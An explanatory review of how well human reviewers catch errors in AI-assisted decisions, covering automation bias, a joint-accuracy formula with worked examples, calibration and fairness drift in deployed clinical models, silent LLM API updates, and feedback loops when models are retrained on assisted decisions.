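# Drift and bias in decisions made jointly by people and AI, and whether human reviewers catch them

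## How a joint decision is made, and what counts as catching an error

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer model recommends and a person decides. Radiologists read scans that software has already marked, recruiters work through lists that software has ranked, and judges setting bail see a risk score next to the file. The person may accept or reject the recommendation, and usually answers for the result. Much of the case for this arrangement rests on the power to reject, because models make mistakes and someone with training ought to stop them before they reach a patient or an applicant.

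Human reviewers do not necessarily catch a model's errors. A model that worked well in its first year can lose accuracy as its cases change, which is one form of drift. Its errors can also fall more heavily on some groups of people than on others. A reviewer who works with the same model every day may check it less over time. Judging whether reviewers catch these problems requires knowing what counts as a caught error and how good a reviewer must be before review improves decisions.

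### One case, from scan to training data

A patient comes to an emergency department after a fall and has a CT scan of the head. Software passes the images to a model trained on earlier scans. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar case, in which the model highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist or emergency clinician looks at the flags, interprets the images and quickly decides what to do.

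The hospital or the vendor sets a threshold that turns a probability into a recommendation. A probability above the threshold puts a flag on the screen, and one below it leaves the screen blank. Both the flag and the blank screen count as recommendations. The clinician is the reviewer, and any decision she makes that departs from the recommendation is an override, even if the decision turns out to be a mistake.

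The clinician may see the AI's flag before she has formed her own view. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, call this concurrent assistance. They contrast it with a sequential workflow, in which the person commits to an answer, sees the model's answer and then decides again, and they note that many real decisions involve no independent human answer beforehand. The order affects how well review can be measured. In a concurrent workflow, the log entry for an accepted flag is the same whether the clinician looked hard and agreed or barely looked. A sequential record is better, but *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when the person's first answer already matches the advice, nobody can infer whether she relied on it.

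Later events do not always show whether the clinician or the AI was right. A second scan or an operation can confirm a bleed, but a patient who is sent home may never return, and the hospital then doesn't learn whether the scan it called clear really was. Employers have even less to go on, because they never see how a rejected applicant would have done the job. The hospital still keeps the images, the AI's flag and the clinician's report. If developers use those reports as the correct answers when they train the next model, it will learn from any readings that the old flags influenced.

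Correcting this one scan is what Gaube and colleagues call real-time oversight. They distinguish it from systemic oversight, in which someone monitors results over many cases and may have the model retrained or redesigned. A clinician can be good at real-time oversight without seeing the results needed for systemic oversight.

### Over-reliance, silence and two meanings of "bias"

A reviewer can err by accepting wrong advice, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls over-reliance, or by rejecting right advice, which it calls under-reliance. The paper reserves "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

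Automation bias is one way people come to over-rely on machines. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that researchers first described it in aviation and later documented it in clinical decision support. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, gives the formal definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition covers commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong instruction from the machine, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine missed it too and raised no alarm.

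In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka used a simplified flight simulator to measure how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong instructions. Eighty students kept an aircraft symbol on target while watching gauges and a map. Some had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press; the rest had only the instruments. Everyone faced the same 100 events, and on six of them the aid gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, against 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of those six instructions, although Skitka had told them that the instruments were always accurate and the aid was not.

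They underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it caught about 81% of events when it actually caught 94%. They also did better with it than without it, getting 88.67 of the 100 events right compared with 83.68. So an aid can be worth using even if it introduces a kind of error that almost never occurred before.

Pilots make these errors too, not just students at a simulator. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline-type scenarios to pilots of highly automated "glass cockpit" aircraft and found that those who felt personally accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers' own attempt to make pilots feel accountable had no significant effect, so the link may depend more on the pilots themselves than on any instruction they could be given. Similar errors occur in medicine. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct computer alerts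 cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the system failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than a control group that had no alerts.

The omission figures are a reason to treat a blank screen as a recommendation of "nothing here". Otherwise the bleeds that the model misses aren't counted as errors. They may also be the hardest errors to catch, because staff who open only flagged cases will catch none of them, however skilled they are.

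Automation bias describes how a person thinks. In this field, "bias" can also mean a systematic difference in errors or outcomes between groups of people, which is safer to call "group bias". A model can have group bias while its reviewer has no automation bias, or the reverse. Group bias also makes it harder to say what counts as catching an error. Anyone can in principle check whether a head was bleeding, but *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) points out that reviewers must choose a standard of fairness before they can detect an unfair output, and reasonable reviewers may choose differently.

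### When review raises accuracy and when it lowers it

For a yes/no decision with a knowable right answer, three quantities are enough. Let a be the model's accuracy. Let c, the catch rate, be the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects, and f, the false override rate, the share of correct recommendations that she changes to wrong ones. Joint accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct, is then

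J = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

The term a(1 − f) covers cases where the model was right and the reviewer kept its answer, and (1 − a)c covers cases where the model was wrong and she corrected it. Schoeffer and colleagues divide final accuracy into the same two parts, which they call correct adherence and correct overrides. Rejecting a wrong answer yields the right one when there are only two possible answers, but with more than two she can replace one wrong answer with another, so c has to count only the changes that produce the right answer.

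Suppose a reviewer catches 40% of wrong recommendations and wrongly changes 3% of right ones. These numbers are illustrative.

| Model's accuracy | Wrong recommendations per 1,000 cases | Wrong ones she corrects | Right ones she spoils | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 80 | 24 | 85.6% |
| 90% | 100 | 40 | 27 | 91.3% |
| 97% | 30 | 12 | 29 | 95.3% |

The reviewer is the same in every row. She helps with the 80% model but does more harm than good with the 97% model, because there are few errors for her to catch and many correct answers she can wrongly change.

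Subtracting a from both sides of the formula gives the general condition. The gain from review is J − a = (1 − a)c − af, so review helps only when

(1 − a)c > af

Review improves accuracy only if the ratio c/f exceeds the odds that the model is right, a/(1 − a). This reviewer breaks even when the model's accuracy is c/(c + f), or 93.0%. To break even with the 97% model, she would have to catch 97% of all errors at her current rate of false overrides, or keep catching 40% and cut her false overrides from 3% to about 1.2%.

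The number of overrides is therefore a poor measure of how well people review AI recommendations. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an extreme example in which a model is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time. Joint accuracy can then be anything from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which recommendations people reject.

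The formula holds c and f fixed while a varies, but Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people over-rely on highly reliable automation and under-rely on poor automation. The formula also gives every error the same weight. If the 12 corrections in the bottom row caught missed bleeds and the 29 spoiled answers led to unnecessary repeat scans, a hospital might well still want the review, though it could not claim that review makes the decisions more accurate.

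### Sensitivity and readiness to override

A reviewer who wants a better catch rate has an easy way to get one, which is to override more often. Signal detection theory, a standard psychological model of how people pick a signal out of noise, separates that from actually getting better at the task. Here the signal is a wrong recommendation. Each recommendation leaves the reviewer with some amount of doubt. Wrong ones produce more doubt on average, but the two spreads overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between their averages in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out; at d′ = 0 she cannot tell signal from noise at all. The response criterion is the amount of doubt at which she overrides. (Many papers call this "response bias", yet another use of the word.)

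If both spreads are normal curves of equal width, d′ = z(c) − z(f), where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. The example reviewer, with c = 0.40 and f = 0.03, has a d′ of about 1.63.

Now her manager circulates a warning that the system makes mistakes. If the warning only makes her readier to override, it shifts her criterion and leaves her sensitivity, d′, unchanged. Suppose her false override rate rises to 10%. Her catch rate then rises to about 64%, but joint accuracy with the 90% model falls from 91.3% to 87.4%, below what the model achieves alone. With a model that is only 60% accurate, the same shift raises joint accuracy from 74.2% to 79.4%. If she had instead reached the 64% catch rate through better sensitivity, with false overrides still at 3%, joint accuracy with the 90% model would have been 93.7%. A warning can also improve sensitivity if it leads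 her to check evidence she had been skipping. Her catch rate alone is not enough to tell whether the warning changed her criterion or her sensitivity.

Sensitivity also limits how much careful review can achieve. If the reviewer has a d′ of 1.63 and both kinds of error are equally bad, she does best with the 97% model by overriding about four cases in every thousand, which raises joint accuracy to 97.1%. Overriding much more often would make the joint result worse than the model's alone.

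Some leaning toward the model is therefore correct. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) reaches the same conclusion by treating the bleed, rather than the model's error, as the signal to detect. In that analysis, the best reviewer needs less evidence to conclude that there is a bleed when the system has raised an alert, and more when it has not. This differs from automation bias because the reviewer still looks at the evidence.

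Real reviewers can differ greatly in their criterion and hardly at all in sensitivity. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from skin cancer to deepfakes. When a person's own answer clashed with the AI's, the person switched 34% of the time if the AI was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two candidate answers on low-confidence questions. They took up the suggestion 77.0% of the time when the model was right and 61.0% when it was wrong. The second group accepted advice far more often, yet the two pairs of rates convert to similarly poor d′ values of 0.43 and 0.46. The comparison is rough, since Berger and colleagues' rates cover only disagreements, but it suggests that telling people to trust the model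 more, or less, would not have fixed the main problem, which was their poor ability to tell right advice from wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar distinction in terms of payoffs, separating what people lose by following advice too often or too rarely from what they lose by failing to tell cases apart.

### Two standards for successful review

The data from Berger and colleagues also allow a crude check of the condition for review to help. The AI was right 77% of the time. It disagreed with the person's own view and was right in 21% of cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%. In these disagreements, people rejected correct advice about two times in three, which lost about 14 correct answers per 100 cases, and they saved about 10 by rejecting wrong advice. On those averages, and assuming that nobody drops an answer the AI agrees with, the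 joint result is three or four percentage points less accurate than the AI alone. The same people were still more accurate with advice than without it.

Whether review succeeded depends on what the joint result is compared with. One standard, which Schoeffer and colleagues call complementarity, requires the joint result to be more accurate than the model alone (J > a). The other requires only that it be at least as accurate as the person without the model (J ≥ h, where h is the person's unaided accuracy). In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) use slightly different terms, "augmentation" for doing better than the human alone and "synergy" for doing better than both the human and the AI.

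They illustrate the gap with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people 55% and the two together 69%, so people did better with the AI's help but worse than the AI alone. In classifying bird images, the figures were 73%, 81% and 90%, so the two together beat both the AI and the people alone. A pair can also beat the AI but do worse than the person alone. The hypothetical reviewer raises the model's 60% to 74.2%, but if she would have scored 85% unaided, the hospital should switch the model off.

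The hotel pattern is the usual one across many experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and measured differences in standard deviations (a statistic called Hedges' g). People working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the person and the AI. The combination scored 0.46 higher than the better of the two when people outperformed the AI, and 0.54 lower when the AI was stronger, which is the direction expected from the formula. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. They found a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a shortfall of 0.35 against the better of the two. The exact figures deserve some caution because AI agents did the screening and data extraction with only small human audits, and the shortfall is based on 171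 of the 1,955 measured effects. Results also vary too much between experiments for either average to predict what will happen in a given clinic.

Those 171 effects suggest that studies often leave out a comparison with the model alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 clinical studies, 86 of which compared clinicians with and without AI. Of the 67 such comparisons in diagnosis, only 36 also reported how the AI did by itself. The other 31 can show that a tool helped clinicians, but not that clinicians using the tool did better than the tool alone.

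Vaccaro and colleagues grant that the comparison with unaided people can be the useful one where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. It is certainly the right one for a hospital deciding whether to buy the model. But official descriptions of oversight seem to set a higher standard. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) describes effective oversight as human involvement with "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes", and the natural way to measure that impact is to compare the result with what the system would have done alone. A hospital that counts on its clinicians to catch the model's mistakes needs this second comparison even if it would never let the model run alone.

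## How a deployed model changes in accuracy and fairness

To work out whether review is worthwhile, a hospital needs to know how accurate the model is. It usually has a figure from tests before deployment, but that figure can go out of date even if the model itself doesn't change. The formula for joint accuracy rearranges to J = c + a(1 − c − f), so each percentage point of accuracy the model loses lowers joint accuracy by 1 − c − f points. For the reviewer in the earlier examples, the drop is 0.57 points, so she makes up for a little under half of any loss. This assumes she catches the new errors as often as the old ones, which may be optimistic if they come from a change she doesn't know about.

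### Why an unchanged model gets worse

A predictive model estimates an outcome, Y, from inputs, X, such as age and blood pressure. Its training data had a certain mix of inputs, P(X), frequency of the outcome, P(Y), and probability of the outcome given the inputs, P(Y|X). All three can change after training.

P(X) changes when a new housing estate brings many young families to a clinic whose model was trained mostly on retired people. The link between symptoms and illness may be the same, but the model had few young patients to learn it from. P(Y) changes every winter, when flu becomes more common. People with flu cough as much as they did in summer, but any given cough is more likely to be flu, so a model trained only on summer data will underestimate the probability. P(Y|X) changes when fraudsters start to imitate parcel-delivery texts. A message that was once almost always genuine is now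 often a scam, even though its wording is the same.

The categories overlap, since flu season also changes the probability of flu given a cough. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) uses the common shorthand "data drift" for a change in the inputs and "concept drift" for a change in how the inputs relate to the desired output. Drift can affect a model abruptly. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) describe how the unusual mix of patients and symptoms early in the coronavirus pandemic raised one sepsis model's alerts by 43% and led to its temporary shutdown.

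A hospital can also change how it records data while its patients and their diseases stay the same. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, calls this workflow-induced drift, meaning a change in the availability, timing or meaning of data that comes from how staff work and how their systems are set up. Suppose doctors order a certain blood test only for patients who worry them. A model can then use the presence of a result to predict a bad outcome. If the hospital adds the test to its standard admission panel, everyone has a result and its presence no longer predicts anything. A form that fills in "no pain" by default can cause similar problems, and so can a nurse entering the morning's readings at the end of her shift. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* lists new analysers, analytical methods, reference intervals and report formats among the local laboratory changes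 that can invalidate an earlier evaluation.

### Ranking patients and estimating their risk

A model that predicts risk has to rank patients correctly and estimate each patient's risk accurately, and it can keep doing one after it has stopped doing the other. The usual measure of ranking, or discrimination, is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score wouldn't change it.

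Calibration concerns the numbers themselves. Of the patients whom a well-calibrated model puts at 10%, about 10% have the outcome. Analysts check this by fitting a line on the scale of log odds:

log odds of the outcome = α + β × log odds of the prediction

Perfect calibration gives an intercept, α, of 0 and a slope, β, of 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.7 and an intercept of 0, patients with a predicted risk of 80% have an actual risk of about 73%, and patients with a predicted risk of 5% have an actual risk of about 11%. If the slope is 1, a negative intercept means every prediction is too high, so an intercept of −0.69 means the true odds are half the predicted odds.

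Suppose a hospital sends a nurse to every patient with a predicted risk of 10% or more. In this invented ward of 1,000 patients, 62 will deteriorate. The columns differ only in the model's predictions.

| Patients | True risk | Prediction, well calibrated | Prediction, intercept −0.69 | Prediction, intercept +0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2% | 2% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| 250 | 6% | 6% | 11.3% | 3.1% |
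| 100 | 15% | 15% | 26.1% | 8.1% |
| 50 | 40% | 40% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| **Patients flagged** | | 150 | 400 | 50 |
| **Deteriorating patients flagged** | | 35 of 62 | 50 of 62 | 20 of 62 |

The AUROC is 0.78 for all three sets of predictions because they rank the patients in the same order. But the nurses have 400 patients to see with one set and 50 with another, and with 50 they miss two thirds of those who will deteriorate. A monthly report that tracked only the AUROC would not show this problem.

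### Four clinical systems after deployment

Kopanitsa followed four systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months each. System A predicted transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, and System B predicted sepsis. System C supported diagnosis in specialist outpatient clinics, mainly from laboratory data. System D used features of CT and MR images to predict a bad outcome within 30 days. Each system produced between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions. Nobody retrained the systems or changed their thresholds during the study, so any change in performance came from the conditions around them.

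The study compares performance at validation, in the first six months after deployment, and after those six months. The table gives the values in that order.

| System | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (deterioration) | 0.82 → 0.81 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.88 → 0.71 | 0.02 → −0.18 → −0.36 |
| B (sepsis) | 0.80 → 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.86 → 0.69 | 0.01 → −0.21 → −0.41 |
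| C (diagnosis) | 0.84 → 0.83 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.93 → 0.85 | −0.01 → −0.09 → −0.17 |
| D (imaging) | 0.86 → 0.83 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.95 → 0.89 | 0.00 → −0.08 → −0.19 |

In systems A and B, calibration worsened detectably before discrimination did. In the first six months, their AUROC fell by only 0.01, well within the margin of error, while their calibration slopes fell by 0.13 and their intercepts moved clearly away from zero. System C changed in the same direction but less. System D did not fit this pattern. Its AUROC had already dropped by 0.03 in the first six months, when its slope was still statistically compatible with 1, and it went on to lose more discrimination than any other system. Averaged over the four systems, the slope fell by 0.11 in the first six months and the AUROC by 0.02, but these numbers are on different scales, so they can't show by themselves that calibration suffered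 more.

System A's probabilities had become unreliable, but it is harder to tell from these figures what happened on the wards, because analysts fit the intercept in two ways. Some fit it together with the slope, as in the equation above, and others hold the slope at 1, so that the intercept measures the average error. Kopanitsa does not state which convention the study follows. If the study fitted the two together, patients whom System A put at 10% in the later period had a true risk of about 12.8%, and a 10% threshold would flag too few people. If it held the slope at 1, an intercept of −0.36 means that predictions were too high on average, and the same threshold would probably flag too many.

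Kopanitsa then looked for factors associated with the falling slope. Missing inputs were negatively associated with the slope in all four systems, with standardised coefficients from −0.42 in System A to −0.21 in System D. Late data also had a negative association in every system except C. The inputs missing in A and B were mostly time-sensitive, such as recent vital signs and laboratory results still pending when the model ran. Changes in patient demographics had coefficients between −0.03 and −0.06, none distinguishable from zero. In the two systems that recorded how often clinicians acknowledged or overrode alerts, those rates were not associated with the decline either.

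Missing and late inputs can serve as an early warning because a hospital can count them as soon as a prediction is made, but has to wait to learn whether the prediction was right. The wait was one to three days for System A, up to two weeks for B, up to a month for D and two to eight weeks for C. Kopanitsa reports that changes in missing and late data appeared before changes in calibration or alongside them, but gives no typical lead time or false alarm rate. Missing inputs were most informative in Systems A and B, where outcomes arrived soonest and a hospital could have checked calibration directly without much delay. In System D, a change in which features were available was a stronger signal (−0.37) than missing inputs.

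The study is observational, and monthly figures over 18 to 24 months give few data points per system. Two steady trends over the same months will look related whatever their cause. Kopanitsa's pooled analysis accounts for time, and the associations held up when any one system was left out. This supports a link, but it does not establish that fixing the missing data would have restored calibration. Because the systems are anonymous, outsiders cannot match the declines to a new form or a software change. The sizes of the declines may also be specific to this organisation. The study excluded systems with frequent retraining or threshold changes, so it describes models that nobody maintained.

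### Errors that grow for one group

A model can get worse for some people while its overall performance figure holds steady, as *KAISEN* (2026) warns about clinical risk models. Suppose 90% of a hospital's patients belong to one group and 10% to another, and the model is 90% accurate for both. If accuracy rises to 91% in the large group and falls to 81% in the small one, overall accuracy is still exactly 90%. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* defines fairness drift as performance drift that differs between subpopulations.

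Whether an auditor finds fairness drift can depend on what she measures. Suppose a model flags 80% of people who have a condition and 10% of people who don't, in two groups where 20% have it. It flags 24% of each group, and two thirds of the flags are right. Then the condition's frequency falls to 10% in one group. If people with the condition look the same to the model as before, and so do people without it, the model's error rates stay the same, and an auditor who compares them will report no problem. But the model now flags 17% of that group, and a reviewer going through those flags would find that only 47% are right. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) derives the general result: the share of people flagged changes linearly with the condition's frequency, while the share of flags that are right follows a curve and can drop sharply after a small change in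 frequency.

Davis and colleagues provide the longest clinical record of such changes. They used data on 1,739,666 operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs facilities from 2013 to 2023 to study models that predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They based the models on the design of a widely used surgical risk calculator, trained them only on the 2013 cases and did not include race as an input. They measured performance every quarter for ten years, comparing Black with White patients and women with men.

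The pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both Black and White patients, but it fell faster for Black patients, widening the gap between the groups. The model had started out 1.3 percentage points more accurate for Black patients, so the faster decline presumably erased that lead before opening a gap in the other direction. Pneumonia followed only about 2% of operations, so accuracy depends almost entirely on how the model handles the other 98%. The widening gap therefore mostly reflects false alarms and gives little information about missed pneumonias. Gaps in calibration between Black and White patients were generally stable for all three outcomes, and the readmission model declined overall without any drift in racial fairness.

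The accuracy gap between women and men widened for all three outcomes. The pneumonia model's calibration gap narrowed over the same years, which made the model fairer by that measure, but only because predictions for men got worse while those for women stayed the same.

Davis and colleagues also recalibrated a version of each model whenever its overall calibration deteriorated, which happened twice for mortality, four times for pneumonia and six times for readmission. For pneumonia, this improved predictions for both racial groups but did not close the gap between them. The updates returned the readmission model's accuracy gap between the sexes to near its starting size, partly contained the mortality model's gap and made no difference to the pneumonia model's. The pneumonia model's calibration gap between the sexes had narrowed without updates, but the updates reversed this because they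 helped men more. Men account for 91% of the cases and so dominate any update fitted to the whole population.

The researchers made many comparisons in this exploratory study without correcting for them, though they did use a stricter significance threshold of 0.01. They ran the models on past records, so no surgeon acted on the predictions. The study can show that fairness gaps change and that routine recalibration may close or widen them, but not how a reviewer would have changed the outcome for either group.

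Fairness can drift in administrative decisions for much simpler reasons. *Fairness Drift* (2026) examines a model that values property. Suppose it values two houses correctly, and over the next few years prices rise 20% in one neighbourhood and 5% in the other. The first house's official value is then 83% of its market price and the second's is 95%. If tax follows the official value, the second owner pays relatively too much, even though neither the model nor its valuations have changed. The paper notes that price movements alone are enough to predict the direction of this drift, and it recommends scheduling fairness audits in response to market changes rather than at fixed intervals. Drift can also reduce unfairness, as it did in the South suburbs, which leaves a smaller gap for a later reform to close.

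A system's own decisions can have the same effect over time. For example, *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) simulates a lender whose refusals lower applicants' credit scores.

### When the supplier changes the model

A hospital or welfare office that uses a large language model to sort requests or draft letters often rents it from a supplier. Its software sends text to the model through an interface, the API, and gets text back. The supplier can replace the model, or change its hidden instructions, its safety filters or the hardware it runs on, while the customer's software keeps running as before. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) lists possible effects on the customer, including lower accuracy, refusals of requests the model used to accept, and output in a format that the customer's software can no longer read.

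A supplier can change a model without changing its name. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found that one name in DeepSeek's interface, "deepseek-chat", covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. Customers can often avoid this by requesting a dated version. All nine suppliers in the study had dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two published a central list showing which version each general name currently pointed to. None gave outsiders a way to check that the model they were using was the one in the supplier's published safety evaluations. One researcher scored the suppliers and a co-author audited the evidence, so individual scores may be open to dispute.

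To find out how often deployed models change, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to 189 model endpoints (a given model at a given supplier) every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities each model assigned to possible first words of its reply. Because these probabilities vary slightly between requests, the researchers compared each day's average with the previous day's and flagged only very large jumps. In controlled tests, the method could detect as little as one step of further training.

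They found 37 suspected changes at 29 of the endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download, so customers might expect them to stay the same wherever they run. The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed none. The researchers could not confirm the changes independently. Of the four companies they asked, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or show whether the answers got worse. It works only where the supplier discloses the probabilities, which about a quarter of the endpoints on one large gateway did.

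Small medical studies give some idea of how updates affect chatbots' answers. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* put the same 12 clinical scenarios to chatbots in April 2024 and March 2025. Gemini changed its answer in seven, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. Some of the new answers were closer to clinical guidelines and others were further away. Updates may not explain all of these changes, because chatbots can also answer the same question differently on the same day. *Large language model processing capabilities of ChatGPT 4.0* compared GPT-4o's treatment suggestions for four cancer cases in August 2024 and August 2025, and found that the average score rose from 0.5 to 0.88 under the same model name.

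An update can matter to a reviewer even if it leaves accuracy unchanged. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests for which the old and new versions produce different types of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the case to a person. Suppose an office runs 1,000 old cases through both versions and 60 come out differently, with 30 errors fixed and 30 new ones introduced. Accuracy is the same, but the measure is 6%, and a reviewer who had learned where the old version went wrong would be looking for 30 errors that are no longer there. The office would still have to read the 60 cases to find out which changes were improvements. It would also have to check the content of replies separately, because the measure would not count a case where both versions draft a reply to the same claimant but the new one gets the amount wrong.

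## What happens when a model is retrained on decisions it influenced

When a model drifts, developers usually retrain it on recent cases, but the old model helped decide those cases. For example, a radiologist wrote her report after seeing the model's flag, and a bank has repayment records only for the people it lent to. Retraining can pass both the old model's and the reviewer's mistakes on to the new model, and a test on the same records may not reveal them.

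### Predictions that change their own data

Machine learning usually assumes that a model has no effect on the data it learns from. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) drops this assumption. A prediction is performative if it influences the thing it predicts. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two examples. If a website's model predicts that a visitor will like a video, the site displays it prominently, which makes her more likely to watch it. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and the road fills up.

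In the theory, D(θ) denotes the data that result from deploying a model with parameters θ. A developer who retrains finds the parameters that best fit those data and deploys them, which changes the data again. The cycle ends at a stable point, where the best model for the current data is the one already in use. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because nothing in the data contradicts the model even if a better one exists.

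In a hypothetical group of borrowers, 5% would default at the lowest interest rate. The lender charges more when it predicts more defaults, and each percentage point of predicted risk raises the default rate by half a percentage point. If the lender predicts 5%, then 7.5% default. It retrains its model on that result and predicts 7.5%, and 8.75% default. With further retraining, the predictions settle at 10%, where exactly 10% default and the model looks perfectly calibrated. Had the lender predicted 0% and charged everyone the lowest rate, only 5% would have defaulted, and its average squared prediction error would also have been lower, at 0.05 instead of 0.09.

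Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if the loss function (the measure of error that training minimises) is smooth and strongly convex, and the data respond weakly enough to the model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) removes the limit on how the data respond, for algorithms that update as data arrive and whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model. Both results concern whether the model stabilises, and a model can stabilise at a bad point, as the lender's did.

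### Training on assisted decisions

The lender's predictions changed how many people defaulted. A flag on a CT scan can change what the clinician writes in her report, but not whether the patient has a bleed. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) adapts the theory to cases like the CT scan.

The researchers consider a firm whose experts make decisions after seeing a model's recommendations. Every problem has a true answer, but finding it would cost too much, so the firm uses the experts' decisions instead to train and test the next model. For simplicity, the researchers assume perfect learning, so the new model reproduces the last round's decisions exactly, including the mistakes.

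Whether successive models get better or worse depends on what Sühr and colleagues call the collaborative characteristic function, which relates a model's quality on its own to the average quality of the decisions people make with its help. If the next model learns perfectly from those decisions, its quality will match theirs. For example, if people make decisions that are 80% accurate with the help of a model that is 70% accurate, the next model will be 80% accurate, and the one after that will depend on how well people decide with the 80% model. The process is stable when people's decisions are, on average, exactly as good as the model's recommendations.

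Sühr and colleagues prove that quality eventually reaches a stable point if people never make the recommendations worse, or if they never improve them. Between rounds, quality never falls in the first case and never rises in the second. It has to stabilise because it has upper and lower limits and any change in it has a minimum size, so it cannot keep moving in one direction forever.

In practice, people may improve some models and worsen others, so accuracy can settle at more than one level. Suppose reviewers improve models that are less than 70% accurate or between 85% and 95% accurate, and make all others worse. If each retraining changes accuracy only slightly, a model that starts at 84% will fall to 70%, and one that starts at 86% will rise to 95%. The firm could not tell whether its model was getting better or worse, because each new model would match its experts' latest decisions perfectly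 in both cases.

The formula for joint accuracy is one such function. The following illustration is not from Sühr and colleagues. It uses the reviewer from the earlier examples, who catches 40% of wrong recommendations and wrongly changes 3% of right ones. With a model of accuracy u, joint accuracy is 0.40(1 − u) + 0.97u, so each retraining turns u into

0.40 + 0.57u

| Number of retrainings | Model that starts at 97% | Model that starts at 80% |
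|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 95.3% | 85.6% |
| 2 | 94.3% | 88.8% |
| 3 | 93.8% | 90.6% |
| 5 | 93.3% | 92.2% |

Both models approach the reviewer's break-even accuracy, c/(c + f) or 93.0%, because each retraining builds the accuracy she adds or removes into the model. Each round closes 43% of the remaining gap. After five rounds, a hospital that paid extra for the 97% model would have little of its accuracy advantage left.

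The result depends on c and f staying constant. If the reviewer stopped overriding the model, both would be zero and the model would keep its starting accuracy indefinitely, however low. If her catch rate changed with the model's accuracy, there could be more than one stable point.

The assumption that the model learns perfectly also matters. A real model might average out clinicians' occasional slips and become more accurate than the reports it learned from, though it would still copy any mistake that clinicians make consistently. Or it might learn the reports badly and be less accurate than they are. Sühr and colleagues show that the process can still reach a stable point in either case, but a different one. In the illustration, losing two percentage points at every retraining lowers the stable point to 88.4%, and gaining one percentage point raises it to 95.3%.

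The illustration also assumes that every training label is an assisted decision. If follow-up instead established the right answer in a random fifth of cases, the stable point would be 95.6%. Sühr and colleagues recommend such checks, either by outside experts or by following up with patients. At the least, they recommend training only on decisions that the firm has good reason to trust.

### The knapsack experiment

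To estimate a collaborative characteristic function, Sühr and colleagues used the knapsack problem because people find it hard but researchers can compute the best answer. Participants saw 18 items, each with a weight and a value, and tried to pack the most valuable set within a weight limit. Their score was the value they packed as a percentage of the maximum possible. Packing items at random until the bag is full scores about 60%, so a score of 90% is only about 30 percentage points better than random packing.

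In the study, 1,408 people each completed ten problems. The researchers excluded those who reloaded the page or used the back button, which left 1,289 for the analysis. Some participants worked without advice, and others saw recommendations from one of six models, whose average scores ranged from 72% to 92%.

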